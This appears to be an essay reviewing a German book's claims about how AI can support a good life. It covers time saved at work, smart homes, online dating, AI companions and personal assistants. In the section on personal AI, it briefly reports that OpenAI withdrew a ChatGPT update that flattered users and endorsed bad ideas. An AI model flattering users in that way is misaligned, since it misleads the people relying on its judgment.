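In his endorsement of the book, the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald writes that Uhle shows how AI, if people use it properly, can and will contribute to a good life, and he adds "analogue!" to specify which kind. He probably means that technology should serve the parts of life that take place away from it, as an app does when it books a doctor's appointment in a minute but not when it keeps its user scrolling until midnight. A strict reading would be too narrow, because it would exclude a weekly video call with a grandmother abroad from real life but include a dull conversation in a lift.

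Philosophers have long disagreed about how much reality matters to a good life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought people had good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel that they are doing them. David Chalmers replies in *Reality+* (2022) that a virtual world need not be an illusion, since people can make real choices and real friends there. His reply works well for two people who meet in a computer game, but less well for someone whose companion is a program, unless the program has a mind.

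### More time through smart apps

The promise that an app will give users "more time for the essentials" holds only if the time saved stays free and users know what the essentials are, which an app cannot decide for them.

A made-up example shows how the time saved by AI can disappear. An office worker spends 100 minutes a day answering ten messages, at ten minutes each. An AI assistant cuts this to four minutes per message, so she finishes in 40 minutes and gains an hour. But her colleagues have the same assistant and begin to write more. Once she has to answer 25 messages a day, she is back to 100 minutes. At 30 messages she spends 120 minutes, 20 more than before she had the assistant. It still saves her six minutes per message, so she would be worse off giving it up while her colleagues kept theirs.

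The sociologist Hartmut Rosa made this kind of argument well known in Germany with *Beschleunigung* (2005). He argues that people run short of time when the number of things they do grows faster than the speed at which they do them. Uhle may well agree, given that the organiser of his Hamburg evening advertised it with the phrase "hamster wheels of everyday life". He had already encountered the problem in the 2018 trend report, which left open what people would do with the time they saved by shopping online.

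In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined what happens to time saved at work. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, and most of that time went into other tasks. Chatbots had no measurable effect on recorded hours or earnings, and the study ruled out changes of more than 1%.

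This supports the suspicion that faster work does not by itself give people more free time. It does not show the spiral in the example, because hours stayed the same rather than rising. The surveys also predate AI agents that can take over a task for a day, and savings on that scale might force employers to shorten the working week or cut jobs. The study covers only paid work. Someone who finishes a tax return in one evening instead of three probably keeps the other two free, since no employer is there to fill them.

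### Connected devices

S. Fischer says that the Internet of Things is no longer niche. The term refers to everyday objects, such as heaters, locks and washing machines, that exchange data over a network. Their main selling point in the home is convenience. For example, a heating system that detects when its owner is on the way home saves the owner a chore and some fuel.

The history of household machines is a reason not to expect too much from connected homes. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why housewives still worked such long hours after getting washing machines and vacuum cleaners. The machines removed a lot of hard physical labour, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and floors, and women took back work that servants or commercial laundries had once done. A connected home could also create new chores, such as installing updates,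 managing passwords and reconnecting a lock that has gone offline.

Connected devices also raise the question of who is in charge. In 2016 Nest, owned by Google's parent company, switched off the servers for Revolv, a $299 hub for controlling lights and other devices at home. Customers' hubs stopped working, though nothing was wrong with them. Two years later, Uhle's trend report warned of a related loss of control, in which automatic reordering would take buying decisions away from the buyer.

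### More connection through online dating

Online dating has clearly succeeded as a way to find a partner. Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen found that about 39% of heterosexual couples in the United States who met in 2017 had met online. It is especially useful to people with few potential partners nearby, such as gay people in small towns.

S. Fischer describes the promise as more connection "with your fellow human beings", which is much broader than finding one partner. The share of American couples who met through friends fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017. Friends who introduce two people usually stay in touch with both, whereas an app gives the couple no shared friends. A person can therefore find a partner faster and still have no more company than before.

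The companies' interests also differ from those of their users. A dating service loses two customers whenever it matches them in a lasting relationship. The dating app Hinge uses the slogan "designed to be deleted", but its owner earns money from subscriptions, and subscribers who quickly find someone stop paying.

In a 2025 study of people from 50 countries, Marta Kowal, Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues asked whether couples who meet online are as happy as others. They surveyed 6,646 people in relationships, 16% of whom had met their partner online. This group reported somewhat lower satisfaction and less intense love. The survey can't show that the way they met was the cause, because people who look for a partner online may differ from others in age, experience or circumstances. It also doesn't account for people who searched online and found nobody, or for those who would still be single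 without the internet. Online dating may have helped that last group a great deal, since their alternative was being alone.

### Virtual partners

S. Fischer lists virtual partners, programs that play a friend or lover in conversation, among things that are "no longer niche phenomena". A spring 2025 survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media supports this, at least for US teenagers. Of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half did so regularly. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships, but that includes practising conversation and looking for friendship, so probably far fewer had anything like a virtual partner.

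Whether AI companions help lonely people seems to depend on how long researchers follow the users. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In one of their studies, participants who talked to a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each conversation.

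Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, ran a longer experiment in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Those who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how they would have fared without one.

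The two studies are compatible, because a conversation with a virtual partner can cheer someone up for the evening and still replace a phone call to a friend. To improve its user's life in the longer run, a virtual partner would have to make them more willing to see other people, or help someone who has nobody to see.

Virtual partners also belong to companies that can change them overnight. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, a popular companion app, removed its erotic role play, and many users felt that they had lost the partner they knew. A human partner can change or leave too, but at least for reasons that concern the relationship, whereas Replika changed because of a business decision. The program had also never loved its users. Someone who thinks a good relationship requires two people who care about each other will call this an imitation of connection, however comforting it is.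 A man of 90 who has outlived his friends may still be better off with it than with no one to talk to.

### Support from a personal AI

The promise in the German description is "Entlastung und Begleitung" (relief and accompaniment). The English page has "support" for the second word, which loses part of the idea. Relief means a person has less to do, as when an assistant fills in a form. Someone who accompanies another person through life knows them, remembers what they said last month and has some influence on what they do next.

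Handing a task to an AI assistant improves a life when the task was a burden and the assistant does it well, but it can do harm when the task was worth doing. A father who has an AI write the speech for his daughter's wedding saves an evening, but he loses the time he would have spent thinking about her. Uhle said on Big Careers, Small Children in 2023 that people have different sources of meaning, so no general list of tasks to hand over will suit everyone. Some people love to cook, for example, while others would gladly never do it again.

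Accompaniment requires trust, and an assistant may be too agreeable to deserve it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. A company that wants people to come back every day has a reason to build an assistant that seldom tells them a plan is foolish, as a good friend sometimes would.

In 2024, S. Fischer forecast that a personal AI would accompany people through everyday life "in the near future". AI use has since grown very fast. OpenAI reported more than 250 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2024, the month the book appeared. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), it reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company, nearly five times as many.

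Those numbers count anyone who uses a product once a week, so they don't show whether AI accompanies people through the day. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues give a better idea of habits in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and university economists. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four per person per day. Most conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships and personal reflection. The forecast was right about how common AI assistants would become, but in mid-2025 most people used ChatGPT as an occasional tool, and few yet had the constant companion the forecast described.

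### What he recommends

Grunwald's condition that people use AI "properly" is the closest the book's publicity comes to a recommendation, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for this. An individual can decide to write the wedding speech without help, but the office worker with thirty messages can't solve her problem alone, because it depends on what her colleagues and employer expect. A firm could agree on fewer messages, or count time saved as time off.

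S. Fischer mentions no demands on companies or the state and no position on AI safety or regulation. The 2018 trend report did make such demands, including one for a digital shopping adviser with no ties to businesses that profit from sales. The same principle would suit a personal AI, which has far more information about its user than a shopping app does. It is uncertain whether Uhle extends it this way.

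### Reception

The reviewers S. Fischer quotes mostly praise how the book is written. In the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, a Cologne daily, Ulla Jürgensonn writes that Uhle explains very complex connections clearly and in a "pleasantly calm" tone. Goldmann finds him entertaining and unbiased. An unattributed review quoted on the German bookseller's page calls the book elegantly written and cleverly argued. Vera Linß of Deutschlandfunk Kultur describes it as "very inspiring" and says it helps get the debate going, though this praise does not imply that she agrees with its conclusions.

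These quotes show that two newspapers and a national radio station covered the book. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so the quotes don't show what else the reviewers thought.

Grunwald calls the book philosophically up to date, and his endorsement carries more weight on the philosophy because he is an expert on the ethics of technology. But he is a professor at KIT, so he and Uhle may have been colleagues, and publishers usually ask for endorsements from people they expect to praise the book.

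S. Fischer has sold the book's Vietnamese rights to the publisher YMATE but lists no sale of English rights.
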